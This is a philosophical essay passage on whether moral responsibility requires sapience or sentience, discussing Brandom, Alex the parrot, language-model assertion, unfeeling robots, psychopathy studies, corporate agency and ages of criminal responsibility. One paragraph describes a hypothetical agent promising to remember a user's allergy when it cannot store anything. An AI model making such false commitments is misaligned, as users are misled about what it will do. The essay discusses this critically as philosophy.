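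That seems a weak reason, because our lack of words for what the dog recognises may only show that our language fits its mind poorly. The dog does behave differently when the number of attackers changes, and for what looks like a good reason. Brandom's better argument is that having one concept requires having many others, and that running away is not much evidence that the dog has any of them.

The castaway is a harder case for him. Suppose a man washes up on her island, and she lures him out onto the rotten branch because she wants his food. She knows the branch will break, and she could leave him alone. She may have an excuse if she has no idea that killing him is wrong, but never having learned to speak is hardly an excuse in itself. Nobody can ask her for her reasons, so she is not answerable in the ordinary way. But the argument from sapience relies on the excuses that a person couldn't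 help it or didn't know, and those don't seem to depend on whether she can talk.

Nelson instead accepts Brandom's standard, at least for the sake of argument, and argues that a real parrot named Alex met it. The psychologist Irene Pepperberg trained and tested Alex, an African grey, for thirty years. He learned labels for more than fifty objects, seven colours and five shapes. Two people taught him by acting out a conversation in front of him. One asked about an object, and the other sometimes got the answer wrong, was scolded, and tried again.

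Nelson doubts that Alex's colour words would impress Brandom, since calling the same block "green" and "four-corner" doesn't show any grasp of what follows from either description. Nelson thinks number words are different, and he takes his reason from the logician Gottlob Frege. If you hand someone a pack of cards and ask "How many?", she can't answer until she knows whether to count cards or packs. A number always goes with a kind of thing, so anyone who can answer the question must connect two concepts.

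Pepperberg showed Alex, a grey parrot, groups of up to six things, and he gave the right number 78.9% of the time. She also put red and blue wood and red and blue wool on a tray and asked him how many things were in one of the four groups. He did about as well as people do.

Pepperberg tested whether Alex knew what followed from a number word or had only learned when to use it. Some children can say how many marbles there are but can't hand over that many when asked. She reversed the question by mixing several groups of objects on a tray and asking, for example, what colour the group of six was. Alex had to start from the number, find the right group and name its colour. He was right 87.9% of the time and made no mistakes in his first ten trials. When she asked for the colour of five and there was no group of five, he began to answer "none", although nobody had trained him to.

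Brandom could reply that Alex grasped a few connections but not enough. Nelson answers that nobody grasps all the connections of any concept, so Brandom needs a threshold between some and all, and it can't just be whatever a typical adult human manages. Another worry is that Alex, like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was picking up cues from the people around him. Nelson replies that Pepperberg controlled for accidental cues in many ways.

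Nelson makes a good case that Alex had concepts. Alex could use number words in both directions, which Brandom's imaginary parrot can't do. It is much less clear that Alex ever committed himself to anything. When Pepperberg tested him on addition, he kept saying that five and nothing made six, even after correction. A person who did this might be standing by her answer, and Ben could ask her why. We can't tell whether Alex was standing by his answer or had failed to learn a new one, and he had no way to show which during the test.

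### The testimony gap

A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict how a text will continue, which lets it produce fluent answers on almost any subject. Unlike the castaway, who responded to reasons without having a language, the model has language, but it is not at all obvious that it is answerable for anything.

Language models can easily infer one claim from another, which Brandom's parrot could not do. If you tell one that a coin is copper, it can work out that the coin conducts electricity and isn't aluminium. Sparrow and Flenady noticed that ChatGPT could sometimes make such inferences with "red" and "green", but they argued that it couldn't stop when a traffic light turned red, and that nobody could hold it responsible for failing to stop. They thought this cast doubt on whether it had the concept "red" at all.

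The first half of that reply is now out of date. Developers also run models as language model agents, which have tools, memory and a control program so that they can carry out long tasks. An agent that classifies a payment as fraudulent may also be able to block it, so its output can have practical consequences of the sort that the two-year-old's announcement lacked. Only the point about responsibility is left, and Sparrow and Flenady's main argument depends on it:

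1. Machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do.
2. To assert something is to take responsibility for it.
3. So machines cannot assert anything, and what they produce is not testimony.

They call the result a "testimony gap", by analogy with the responsibility gap, the worry that a machine may do harm that we can't fairly blame on anyone. You can rely on what a person tells you, and she has to answer for it if she is wrong. The same sentence from a machine is worthless as evidence unless a human vouches for it. They think we overlook the gap because someone has nearly always vouched for the machine before we use it.

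Many people object to weapons that select whom to kill without a human decision. In one example, Sparrow and Flenady point out that it would be no better if a machine only drew up lists of targets and soldiers attacked whoever was on them as a matter of routine. The soldiers would be treating the list as if someone were answerable for it.

"Worthless" is too strong, though. Suppose a hospital has compared a program's readings of several thousand scans with later biopsies and found that they nearly always agree. If the program marks a new scan as cancerous, a doctor has an excellent reason to order a biopsy. Sparrow and Flenady would say, fairly, that she and the hospital are vouching for the program. But the reading is good evidence because of the program's track record, which would have been the same if nobody had been willing to vouch for it. The program still can't provide anyone to explain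 the mistake to a patient whose cancer it missed.

The argument also gives us no new reason to think machines can't be responsible, because that is its first premise. Sparrow and Flenady believe it for reasons that concern remorse and punishment, but they say the argument works whatever reasons we have for accepting the premise. Someone who thinks a machine could one day be responsible can accept the rest of the argument and conclude that such a machine could testify.

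### Do language models assert anything?

Other philosophers have asked directly whether a language model's outputs are assertions, and they disagree about nearly every part of the answer. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces the wider debate about these models to old disagreements over the nature of language and cognition.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If so, a model that produces "The capital of France is Paris" has not said anything true. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues against making a speaker's intentions a condition of taking part in language. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" makes herself understood without any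 complicated intention about what her listener should recognise. Someone who finds "It's raining" written on a note can sensibly take an umbrella, even if the writer was only doodling.

This is persuasive about meaning but less so about assertion, because the note can be useful and even true without anyone having asserted that it was raining. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) quotes Bernard Williams, who thought that to assert something a speaker must decide to say it, whether or not she believes it. The paper also describes a fallback for people who think that models lack beliefs and decisions, which is to call the outputs "quasi-assertions" and say that they pass on information in basically the same way as a person's assertions. Quasi-assertions may be enough for a traveller who asks about the capital of France, but blame requires somebody who made the claim.

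*The Polite Liar* (2025) treats a language model's outputs as full assertions. Its example is a model that tells a user "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to any calendar. On this view, the model has presented itself as being in a position to know, and has broken the rule that people should assert only what they have grounds for. The rule applies to a person who says this but not to a stopped clock that shows three, so we can't use it to show that a model asserts things unless we already know that the rule applies to models.

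Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, considers several positions between these two. One is that a model asserts things on somebody else's behalf, as a spokesman does, though in an ordinary chat there is usually no definite person whose claim it is. Another is that it makes "proto-assertions", like a child still learning to talk. A third is that users are playing a game of make-believe in which they treat the outputs as if a person had made them. Sambrotta prefers to call the outputs simulations of assertion. He thinks that models conform to patterns in how words occur together without following any rule about what those words commit a speaker to.

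Sambrotta's main evidence is how models learn. When adults correct a child, they treat her as having made a claim that she has to put right. Developers also correct models, for instance by having people rate their answers, but Sambrotta thinks this only adjusts the statistics. The difference is real, but it may not settle the question. A neuroscientist could describe how the child learned to talk in terms of connections between brain cells, without mentioning any rules, and the child would still have learned the rules. We need to look at what a model can do after training as well as how the training worked.

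A sensible way to test for commitment is to see what a speaker withdraws when a claim fails. When Ana had to take back her claim about the coin, she also lost her reason for saying that it conducted electricity. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tried something similar on Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models. He treated its short answer on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends as a set of commitments. Then he pressed the model with morally loaded words and told it to suppose that a study had contradicted one of its optimistic assumptions. The model remained coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it didn't clearly withdraw anything. This was one answer from one model, so it is weak evidence about models in general.

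Promises allow a similar test, because they commit a speaker to doing something later. *Empty Commitments* (2026) applies the theory of promising to language model agents, whose abilities depend on how they are set up. An agent might tell a user that it will remember her allergy when it can't store anything after the conversation ends. People also make promises they can't keep, but they can usually find out that they have let someone down and apologise, which an agent without memory can't do. An agent with memory could at least record what it promised and check whether it had done it.

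Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks that no test of this kind could show that a model makes commitments. He argues that making a commitment means occupying a position among people who can challenge you, penalise you and stop trusting you, and that no ability amounts to having that position. He thinks only the humans in a conversation with a model hold it, but he leaves open whether future institutions could give it to a machine.

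Fenoglio is right that good behaviour doesn't automatically give a machine this position, just as a brilliant amateur isn't a member of a chess club until the club admits her. But if institutions may one day admit some machines, they will need a reason to admit those and not thermostats, and the only plausible reason seems to be what the machines can do. Tests like Muhammad's would then matter a great deal. Leighton's view leaves room for this. He thinks models already respond to the norms of language when they take part in it, since they adjust when someone corrects them, but they don't own their claims as commitments for which others can hold them to account.

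Some philosophers are more willing to call a machine sapient. Sambrotta cites Ryan Simonelli's "Sapience without sentience" (2026), which takes an inferentialist approach to language models, in connection with the proposal that sapience can exist without sentience. Inferentialism is Brandom's theory that a concept's content comes from its role in reasoning. If this theory is right, a system that can reliably infer what follows from calling something copper understands the word "copper", even if it has never felt anything.

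Brandom's own account sets two conditions that a language model may not meet. First, a speaker has to undertake a commitment. Second, some sentences must be responses to the world, as "That's red" is when a person sees something red, because Brandom thinks inferences between sentences are otherwise empty. A model that had only ever processed text would fail the second condition, though one that could identify red things through a camera might meet it. Neither condition concerns pleasure or pain. Brandom says that, for Sellars's purposes, it makes no essential difference to knowledge whether something is a device that merely responds to things or a sentient animal.

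## Is sapience enough without the capacity to feel?

On the stronger version of the argument from sapience, a sapient being is a responsible agent even if it can't feel. A creature may not need to feel to know that a coin is copper, but feeling could still affect whether the creature is to blame for passing off a fake. It is hard to tell from everyday experience whether sapience is enough, because almost everything that people seriously blame can also feel, with companies perhaps the one familiar exception.

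Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines computer scientists asking philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent. The scientists can give the robot any ability except phenomenal consciousness, so it will never feel pain or guilt, or even experience seeing blue. Semler argues that it could still act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it did.

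Semler accepts that the robot would need what philosophers call access consciousness. A mental state is access conscious when its content is available to the rest of the mind, such as memory and reasoning. If the robot saw a child in the road, it would have to be able to remember the child and take her into account when deciding where to drive. Semler denies only that this has to feel like anything.

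### Building an agent that feels nothing

Semler thinks a moral agent needs four capacities, and the most basic is the capacity to act. On the standard theory, people act intentionally when their beliefs, desires and intentions cause what they do in the right way. Someone who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but she has no sensation of believing it. Someone who wants a marker to write on a whiteboard needn't feel a craving for it, and her intention to pick it up is mostly a plan.

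Desire is the hardest of these for Semler. The woman wants the marker because she wants to teach, and perhaps she wants to teach because she finds it fulfilling. If every want led back to a feeling in this way, a robot without feelings would have no reason to want a marker. Semler admits that the woman's wants may end in some felt fulfilment, but replies that she isn't feeling it when she wants the marker. That doesn't explain why she wants anything. A better reply may be that people want some things they will never experience, such as for their grandchildren to be happy long after their own deaths. A sceptic could still say that only a creature capable of love would want that.

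A moral agent also needs moral concepts. Toddlers can act, but Semler thinks they aren't moral agents because they don't yet have concepts such as wrongness. Semler argues that the robot could have the concept of pain even though it can't feel pain, because we think about other people's pain without feeling it. The robot could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad.

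Rodogno, one of the philosophers Semler replies to, compares the concept of wrongness with the concept of red. Suppose a blind woman has a device that tells her the frequency of the light coming from whatever she touches. She can say which things are red and infer that they aren't green. But Rodogno thinks she can't grasp how colours are connected with moods, because those connections depend on what the colours look like. Similarly, he thinks nobody can master the concept of wrongness without moral emotions. Semler replies that the blind woman obviously has the concept of red, even if part of it is missing, and can learn from other people that blue calms them.

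The blind woman could use her device to cut the right wire in a fuse box, so she knows enough about colour for many practical purposes. Still, she has to take other people's word for what colours are like. A robot that took people's word that pain is bad would know more than the four-year-old who knows that stealing is wrong only because her mother said so. It could see that pain makes people scream, stops them from sleeping and ruins their plans, and it could use this to work out what to do in cases nobody had told it about.

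Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. Suppose Aleks can take a short way home that will injure a bystander or a longer way that will hurt nobody. He has to notice the bystander, treat her injury as a reason against the short route, and choose the longer one because of it. People often notice such things by feeling alarm or pity, but they can also learn from a phone call that a stranger is hurt. They also sometimes have to act against their feelings, because acting on fear or self-interest would be wrong.

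The last capacity is moral understanding, which Semler distinguishes from following a moral rulebook. She takes her list of the abilities it involves from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why it is wrong to read a friend's diary can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, and see that the same reason applies to reading the friend's messages. None of these abilities requires feeling.

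Some philosophers think that understanding also requires empathy. Semler replies by distinguishing cognitive empathy, which is working out what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling it too. A man can understand why his colleagues' treatment of a woman at work is serious without ever having been in her position. People can also understand that making an octopus suffer is wrong, although nobody can imagine what its suffering is like.

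These examples are persuasive, but everyone in them is conscious. They show that people can use feelings they have had to understand feelings they haven't had, but they don't show that a being that has never felt anything could understand feelings. Semler acknowledges this limitation and says her claim is partly speculative because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She thinks her opponents must now explain what feeling adds.

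### Justice without sentience

The political philosopher John Rawls described citizens as having two "moral powers". One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand, apply and act from fair terms of cooperation. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, which is the ability to have, revise and pursue a view of what would make one's own life go well. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that neither power requires sentience. They mainly discuss what we would owe to artificial beings with both powers, but a sense of justice also matters to what such beings would owe to us.

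The difficult part of a sense of justice is acting from fair principles rather than merely conforming to them. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because customers might check it is conforming to a principle of honesty. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that for Rawls, the important difference between him and an honest shopkeeper is what each would do if cheating became safe and profitable, rather than what each feels. We can't observe other people's motives directly, and Kant thought people can't be certain even of their own. But a being without feelings could be reliably fair in a wide range of circumstances, and researchers could test this by putting it in many more situations than they could arrange for a person.

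Reliability can't be the whole difference, though. One mechanism that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest is software that monitors an AI system and blocks forbidden actions before it carries them out. But a man whose brother grabs his wrist whenever he reaches for the till reliably leaves the money alone without being honest. We want to know whether the agent leaves the money because taking it would be unfair. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest a better way to find this out, by changing a system's internal states directly and seeing which considerations affect its conclusions. That test doesn't depend on feeling either.

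A conception of the good is harder to imagine in a being that feels nothing. Showing a profit isn't good for a spreadsheet, and a critic might say that nothing could be good for an unfeeling machine. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe an artist who is devoted to her work and doesn't care whether she is happy. Her view of what would make her life go well isn't about feelings. They think a machine could have such a view, and could also give weight to other people's interests for their own sake without feeling any warmth toward them. But the artist's devotion may itself be partly a feeling, so it is less clear that an unfeeling machine could be devoted to anything.

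Howells-Whitaker and Lazar can also reply that Rawls wanted citizens to be able to accept his description of a person whatever they believed about the mind, so it can't include the disputed claim that desire requires feeling. That may be a good reason for a state not to make sentience a condition of citizenship, but it is a poor reason to think that an unfeeling being could deserve blame, because the disputed claim might be true. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar sensibly don't rely on this reply alone.

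### Moral zombies

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that an unfeeling robot could at most look like a moral agent. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise just as people do, but it wouldn't feel glad to have saved a life or guilty about having taken one.

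Suppose a moral zombie is standing on a woman's foot, and she asks it to move because it is hurting her. It steps back at once. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the woman's reason, because it has never felt pain. Her main argument is short:

1. A being that feels nothing cannot value anything.
2. A being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons.
3. So a being that feels nothing cannot act for moral reasons.

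Most of the disagreement is about the first premise. Véliz follows David Hume, who thought beliefs can't move anyone to act morally without some passion. When people consider hurting someone, they imagine it and flinch, and when they think of making a friend happy, they look forward to it. She thinks a machine's "values" would be just entries on a list with numbers attached.

Véliz also argues that a machine could follow only rough substitutes for moral reasons. A programmer who wanted a machine to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry, but then it would refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccination, but would always miss others. This is a good objection to a machine that follows a fixed list of rules, but not to one that understands why crying usually matters and can work out that it matters less when a child is being vaccinated.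 Véliz needs a further reason to think that only a machine that feels could do that. Semler makes a similar reply to other philosophers who argue that programmers can't write morality down as rules.

Semler responds to the first premise by arguing that the robot could have desires about other people. It could want a stranger to be well and help him for that reason. She thinks it might even be less selfish than we are, because it would get no pleasure from satisfying its desires about itself. Véliz would say that these aren't really desires, so the two philosophers partly disagree about what a desire is.

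The few people born unable to feel physical pain can still understand that breaking someone's arm is wrong. Véliz can explain this, because she thinks a person needs only some sense of what pleasure and pain are like and need not have felt every kind of pain. Semler asks why so little feeling should make so much difference. Someone who has been sad now and then may have very little idea what depression is like, and a depressed friend might resent her for claiming to know.

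Véliz's best answer would probably be that even mild pain teaches us what it is for something to be bad for someone. A robot could learn everything that people try to avoid and still have no idea why any of it mattered. It would be like a visitor who knows the rules of a card game but can't see why anyone would mind losing. The visitor's understanding has a real gap, but he can still see that the others mind and that cheating would spoil their evening. If he cheats anyway to win their money, it would be odd for him to say that he didn't know any better. Véliz may be right that feeling is how people come to care about morality, but she hasn't shown that a being without feeling can't have a moral reason not to cheat.

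Himma (2009), in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, argues that moral agents must be able to understand moral rules, see which facts make a rule relevant, and apply it correctly in clear cases. For example, they must see that the rule against murder applies to someone who points a loaded gun at a man's head and pulls the trigger. Himma thinks that these abilities and deliberation all presuppose consciousness.

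Himma doesn't think consciousness is enough for deliberation. He counts dogs as agents but not as rational agents, because he thinks that only people can deliberate about reasons. He therefore has to explain what consciousness contributes when people deliberate. A woman deciding whether to take a job has to keep the salary and the long commute in mind together to compare them. But this requires only access consciousness, which Semler's robot would have. If there is also something it is like to weigh up the two, Himma needs to show that she couldn't compare them without that experience.

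### What psychopathic offenders know about wrongness

Psychopaths might provide evidence about whether moral knowledge depends on feeling. Véliz points out that they can be intelligent and talk about moral arguments, but show no real remorse or sympathy for their victims. She concludes that without these emotions they can't appreciate morality. Semler suggests instead that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly. If they aren't moral agents, she thinks the reason might be their poor control over their behaviour rather than their lack of empathy.

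We can investigate this by asking whether psychopaths can distinguish moral rules from conventions. Even young children say that a teacher's permission would make it fine to talk in class but not to hit another child. Semler thinks that having moral concepts plausibly requires at least being able to draw this distinction.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a test of this kind to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders. He told them short stories about children who broke either moral or conventional rules, and asked whether each act would still be wrong if no rule prohibited it. The other offenders distinguished the two kinds of rule, while the psychopaths on the whole did not. The psychopaths were also less likely to mention harm to the victim when explaining why an act was wrong. They treated conventional rules as if they were moral rules, although Blair had expected them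 to treat moral rules as mere conventions.

This unexpected result may have another explanation. A man in custody who wants to seem reformed has a good reason to condemn everything. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl published a study that made this strategy useless. They gave 109 imprisoned offenders, who had varying degrees of psychopathy, a list of acts, told them that half would be wrong even without a rule against them, and asked them to pick out that half. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, although IQ and some separate components of psychopathy did.

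The later study is much larger and deals with the most obvious problem in Blair's. It suggests that many people with severe deficits of remorse and empathy can tell which acts are morally wrong. Véliz could reply that they know only what other people think is wrong, and a sorting task can't rule this out. A man might classify every act correctly by remembering what his teachers said, as someone with no sense of humour might learn which jokes make people laugh.

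Neither study provides much evidence about Semler's robot in any case, because psychopaths are sentient and know what it is like to be in pain, bored or pleased with themselves. At most, the results show that a person can recognise moral wrongs without feeling much for the victims, which is some evidence against the view that moral knowledge requires affective empathy. The results leave open whether a being that had never felt anything could have that knowledge.

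### Resentment, remorse and punishment

Some philosophers think feeling matters to responsibility for a reason that has little to do with knowledge. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson starts from the "reactive attitudes", such as resentment, gratitude and indignation. When we resent someone, we respond to the ill will or indifference her behaviour showed. Strawson contrasts this with an objective attitude, in which we see someone as a problem to manage, cure or train. Most people take this attitude to a faulty boiler, and doctors sometimes have to take it to a patient.

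For Strawson, treating people as responsible largely means being open to attitudes such as resentment towards them as part of ordinary relationships. He thinks resentment is out of place towards a small child, and the Open University's commentary on his essay adds the example of an addict. A being without feelings might be exempt from resentment too. People couldn't share a joke with it, hurt its feelings or make it ashamed, so their dealings with it would be very unlike a friendship or even an ordinary quarrel.

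But the feelings in Strawson's account are mainly those of the blamer. She resents how little the other person cared about her, and that can be a matter of what he took into account. Suppose a man kills his business partner for the insurance money and feels nothing before or afterwards. His coldness makes most people more indignant, because it shows how little his partner's life mattered to him. We might have a similar complaint about a robot that could have given weight to a person's life but gave it none.

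Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, disagrees with Neil Levy's view that access consciousness is the only kind of awareness that responsibility requires. He defends the importance of phenomenal consciousness, partly by appealing to Strawson's emphasis on moral emotions. One reason to agree with him is that blame is often part of an exchange. A woman who tells her brother that he let her down wants him to feel bad about it, and would be disappointed if he only promised to update his plans. Semler acknowledges that her argument won't convince people who put emotions like these at the centre of responsibility.

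Robert Sparrow goes further. He and Flenady explain his view that nothing can be responsible unless we can conceive of it feeling remorse and of punishing it. They think this is a fact about how we use the words, in the same way that it makes no sense to ask whether a number is asleep, and not a prediction about how any particular wrongdoer will feel.

Sparrow and Flenady apply this to machines using Ludwig Wittgenstein's ideas about other minds. To tell whether someone feels remorse or is only annoyed that his plan went wrong, we look at his face and listen to his voice. A machine that looked like a filing cabinet could print "I am sorry", but they doubt there would be any difference between its really being sorry and only seeming sorry.

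But people can show remorse through their actions as well as their faces and voices. A stranger might write to the family of a man he injured years ago, send them money every month without telling anyone, and never drive again. The family could reasonably believe he was sorry without having seen him. A test that depends on the human face could also give the wrong result for an extraterrestrial that suffered terribly but had no face. Sparrow and Flenady accept that the details of their argument are controversial, and that most of the Western tradition has not tied minds to bodies so closely.

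Their point about punishment is more convincing. They think punishment, unlike rehabilitation, involves suffering, so a being that can't suffer isn't a suitable target for it. Véliz similarly thinks that locking up a robot would be only a performance. That seems right, but blame doesn't always lead to punishment. If a man betrays a friend's confidence, she may stop trusting him and demand an explanation without wanting him punished. So the point about punishment gives us a reason to doubt that we could treat an unfeeling being as we treat people, but not to doubt that it could have done something blameworthy.

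### A committee that contradicts itself

People often blame companies, though a company has no feelings of its own. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right and can be responsible for what they do.

Suppose a company sells a garden heater, and a committee of three has to decide whether to recall it. The committee has agreed to recall the heater if and only if it can catch fire in normal use and a recall would reach most owners. The members vote on each question separately.

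| | Can it catch fire in normal use? | Would a recall reach most owners? | Should the company recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bruno | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority votes contradict each other even though each member's answers are consistent. Most members say that the heater is dangerous and most say that a recall would work, so by the committee's rule it should recall the heater, but most also say that it shouldn't.

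List and Pettit proved that no voting method can guarantee complete and consistent group answers while meeting three requirements: it works whatever consistent opinions the members hold, gives every member the same influence, and decides every question in the same way from the members' answers to that question alone. To be consistent, a group has to give up one of these requirements, and it may then have to make a decision that most of its members reject. For example, if the company voted only on the two factual questions and let the answers settle what to do, it would recall the heater even though two of the three members think it shouldn't.

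Suppose the committee goes with its final vote, and a heater burns down a customer's house. Asha voted for a recall, and Bruno and Carla each had a sensible reason for voting against it, even if one of their factual judgments was mistaken. Perhaps none of them deserves much blame. But the committee had recorded that the heater was dangerous and that a recall would work, and it did nothing. The company seems to have ignored reasons it had itself recognised.

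Someone who thinks that only the members can be responsible will reply that they should have noticed the contradiction, which was in the minutes, and that any of them could have asked for another discussion. The members, or whoever set up the committee, also chose this way of voting. On this view, "the company is to blame" is shorthand for saying that several people each failed to do something.

That reply works well for a group of three people, but it is weaker for a company with thousands of employees, each of whom sees a small part of the problem and follows decades-old procedures. If every employee was reasonably careful, the objector has to say that nobody is to blame for the fire. That may sometimes be true, and disliking the answer doesn't show that the company is a responsible agent. But a company can keep records, compare reasons and change its procedures after a complaint, so there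 is at least something to criticise apart from its employees.

If companies can be responsible, feeling may not be necessary for responsibility. Björnsson and Hess, whose view Semler discusses, argue that a company can even have a kind of guilt. It can accept that it did wrong, investigate the cause, compensate the victims and change whatever led to the harm. Semler agrees that this provides everything guilt normally does except the feeling. But she thinks that when a company spills oil into the sea, people still want someone to feel bad about it, which the company can't do.

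Companies are an imperfect comparison for an unfeeling machine because they are made up of people who can feel. If a company recognises that burning down houses is bad, this is probably because some of its employees find it horrifying. Semler's robot would have to recognise this without feeling anything. So the example of companies shows that a responsible agent might have no feelings of its own, but not that an agent could be responsible if no part of it could feel.

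List extends the comparison to machines in "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" (2021). He points out that companies and AI systems are both non-human agents that can pursue goals and affect people's lives, and he tentatively concludes that an AI system could be a responsible moral agent under certain conditions. He thinks regulators should allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if their developers have made them capable of moral agency or someone else has accepted liability. List doesn't make feeling a condition of responsibility, but he thinks a machine that became conscious might have a claim to stronger moral status.

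### Moral agents unlike us

Even if an unfeeling robot could be a moral agent, we might have good reasons not to treat it like a human one. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) rejects what she calls Indifference, the principle that we never have a reason to prefer a conscious moral agent over a non-conscious one to make a moral decision. She assumes for the sake of argument that both would reason equally well.

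Suppose a mechanic is deciding whether to let a customer jump the queue because her cat is ill at home. The customer needs somebody to consider her request fairly and repair her car, and if the mechanic treats her badly, she may be owed some compensation. Semler thinks a robot could do all this. But she thinks a military commander deciding whether to send a soldier on an operation that may kill her is a different case. We expect the commander to feel the weight of the decision and to live with it afterwards. If a robot commander sent the soldier out recklessly, reprogramming it would not be enough.

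Semler explains the difference by separating being responsible from holding someone responsible. The robot would be responsible for a bad decision because it controlled what it did and understood the reasons against doing it. But some of the usual ways of holding someone responsible wouldn't work on the robot, because it couldn't feel guilt or suffer a punishment.

She also assumes that only conscious beings are moral patients, though she notes that some philosophers disagree. If she is right, the robot could wrong us but we couldn't wrong it. It would have to sacrifice itself to prevent even a minor violation of a person's rights, unless other people's interests were at stake. We could punish it for something it hadn't done if that had good results.

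This last consequence is a problem for her claim that the robot could be responsible in the same sense as a person. When people say they didn't know or couldn't help it, they are often trying to show that it would be unfair to blame them. If nothing could be unfair to the robot, it would have no use for such an excuse. Sparrow and Flenady similarly say that something can be responsible only if we can imagine feeling remorse for having blamed it unjustly. It is hard to see why anyone should feel remorse for what they did to a being they couldn't wrong.

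Semler could answer that blame can be mistaken without being unfair. If I accuse the robot of revealing a secret that my cousin revealed, my belief about the robot is false, whether or not the accusation harms it. This is a good answer if blame is a judgment about what an agent did and why, but it doesn't work for the kind of blame that implies the agent deserves to suffer.

An unfeeling robot might therefore be answerable without being fully accountable. We could ask why it revealed a secret, dispute its reasons and expect it to act differently in future. If Angela Smith is right that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, the robot could be as responsible as anyone else. David Shoemaker argues that accountability is a separate kind, which depends on being able to feel what one has done to another person. On his view, the robot could owe us an explanation and perhaps an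 apology, but it would make no sense to resent it for not feeling sorry.

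## Does the line fall at the human species?

The premises of the argument from sapience mention capacities but not human beings. To conclude that only humans can be morally responsible, we also have to believe that only humans are sapient. Bostrom and Yudkowsky report that this is a common view, but people who hold it may mean any of three things.

### What "only humans are sapient" could mean

The argument that sapience is the basis of moral responsibility connects responsibility with abilities such as reasoning, whatever we call them. Some people may use "sapient" to mean something like "having a human mind", which would make it true by definition that only humans are sapient. No discovery could then prove them wrong, but we couldn't use their claim to decide who deserves blame. If we met extraterrestrials who reasoned as well as we do and refused to call them sapient, we would just need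 another word for the abilities they shared with us.

Others may think that only humans are sapient because sapience depends on human nature. Human brains and a human upbringing clearly do produce sapience, but something else might produce it too, just as bats fly without the feathers that help birds fly. To rule out other sapient creatures, a defender of this view needs the stronger claim that nothing without a human nature could be sapient, perhaps because only human beings have rational souls.

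The stronger claim fits badly with evolution. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) points out that new species develop from old ones and that the boundaries between them are porous. The chapter also mentions a suggestion that Neanderthals may have been persons. If sapience arrived with human nature, there must have been a first human who could deserve blame even though her nearly identical parents could not. Someone who believes in souls can accept this, but will find it hard to explain how we could tell that a creature who argued with us had no soul.

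People may also mean that humans are the only sapient beings found so far. This is a claim about the evidence, like the claim that life exists only on Earth. It may already be false, if some other animals act for moral reasons, and it could become false later.

We can test these readings on the Trisolarans, the extraterrestrials in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which McKeown discusses in *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings*. They plan to conquer the Earth. A Trisolaran whose job is to listen for signals picks up a message from us and warns us not to answer, because an answer would reveal our location to his rulers. He knows his own people badly need a new home, but he also understands what an invasion would do to us.

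Most readers probably admire the listener and condemn his rulers without knowing anything about Trisolaran biology. If only humans could be sapient, by definition or by nature, this would be a mistake, like condemning a hurricane. But it is hard to say what the mistake is, because the listener recognises reasons, weighs them and acts on them. If "only humans are sapient" means that we have found no other sapient beings so far, readers are making no mistake, and the novel describes a world in which the claim is false. Only this second reading fits an argument about capacities.

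The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a preference for our own species. He thought that "it's a human being" gives a reason for favouring someone, whereas "he's white" does not. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* replies that the first reason may seem compelling only because we are human ourselves, just as the second may seem compelling to a white supremacist.

Even if Williams is right, his answer doesn't help us decide whom to blame. Loyalty to our species might be a reason to pull a human out of a river before an extraterrestrial, but it would be no reason to blame only the human if the two had robbed a shop together.

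### How old does a child have to be?

If responsibility depends on capacities, being human isn't enough for it. Newborn babies can't recognise reasons and most adults can, so a child becomes responsible at some point in between. Parents can judge this case by case, but legislators usually have to set a fixed age. This is the minimum age of criminal responsibility, below which the law treats children as unable to commit a crime.

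England and Wales set the age of criminal responsibility at 10 and Scotland at 12 (Nation.Cymru, *Raise age of criminal responsibility from 10 to 14, says Bar Council*). Sweden had used 15 since 1864 (Vallentin 2026, *Historisk ændring*). In August 2026 its parliament voted by 281 to 66 to let courts imprison 14-year-olds for particularly serious offences such as murder (Sevinc 2026, *Sweden lowers age of criminal responsibility to 14*). Virginia set a minimum age of 11 for its juvenile courts in the same year. Authorities there had previously brought cases against children as young as six, according to a campaign group's statement (EIN Presswire 2026, *Governor Spanberger Signs Landmark Child Rights Bill Into Law in Virginia*).

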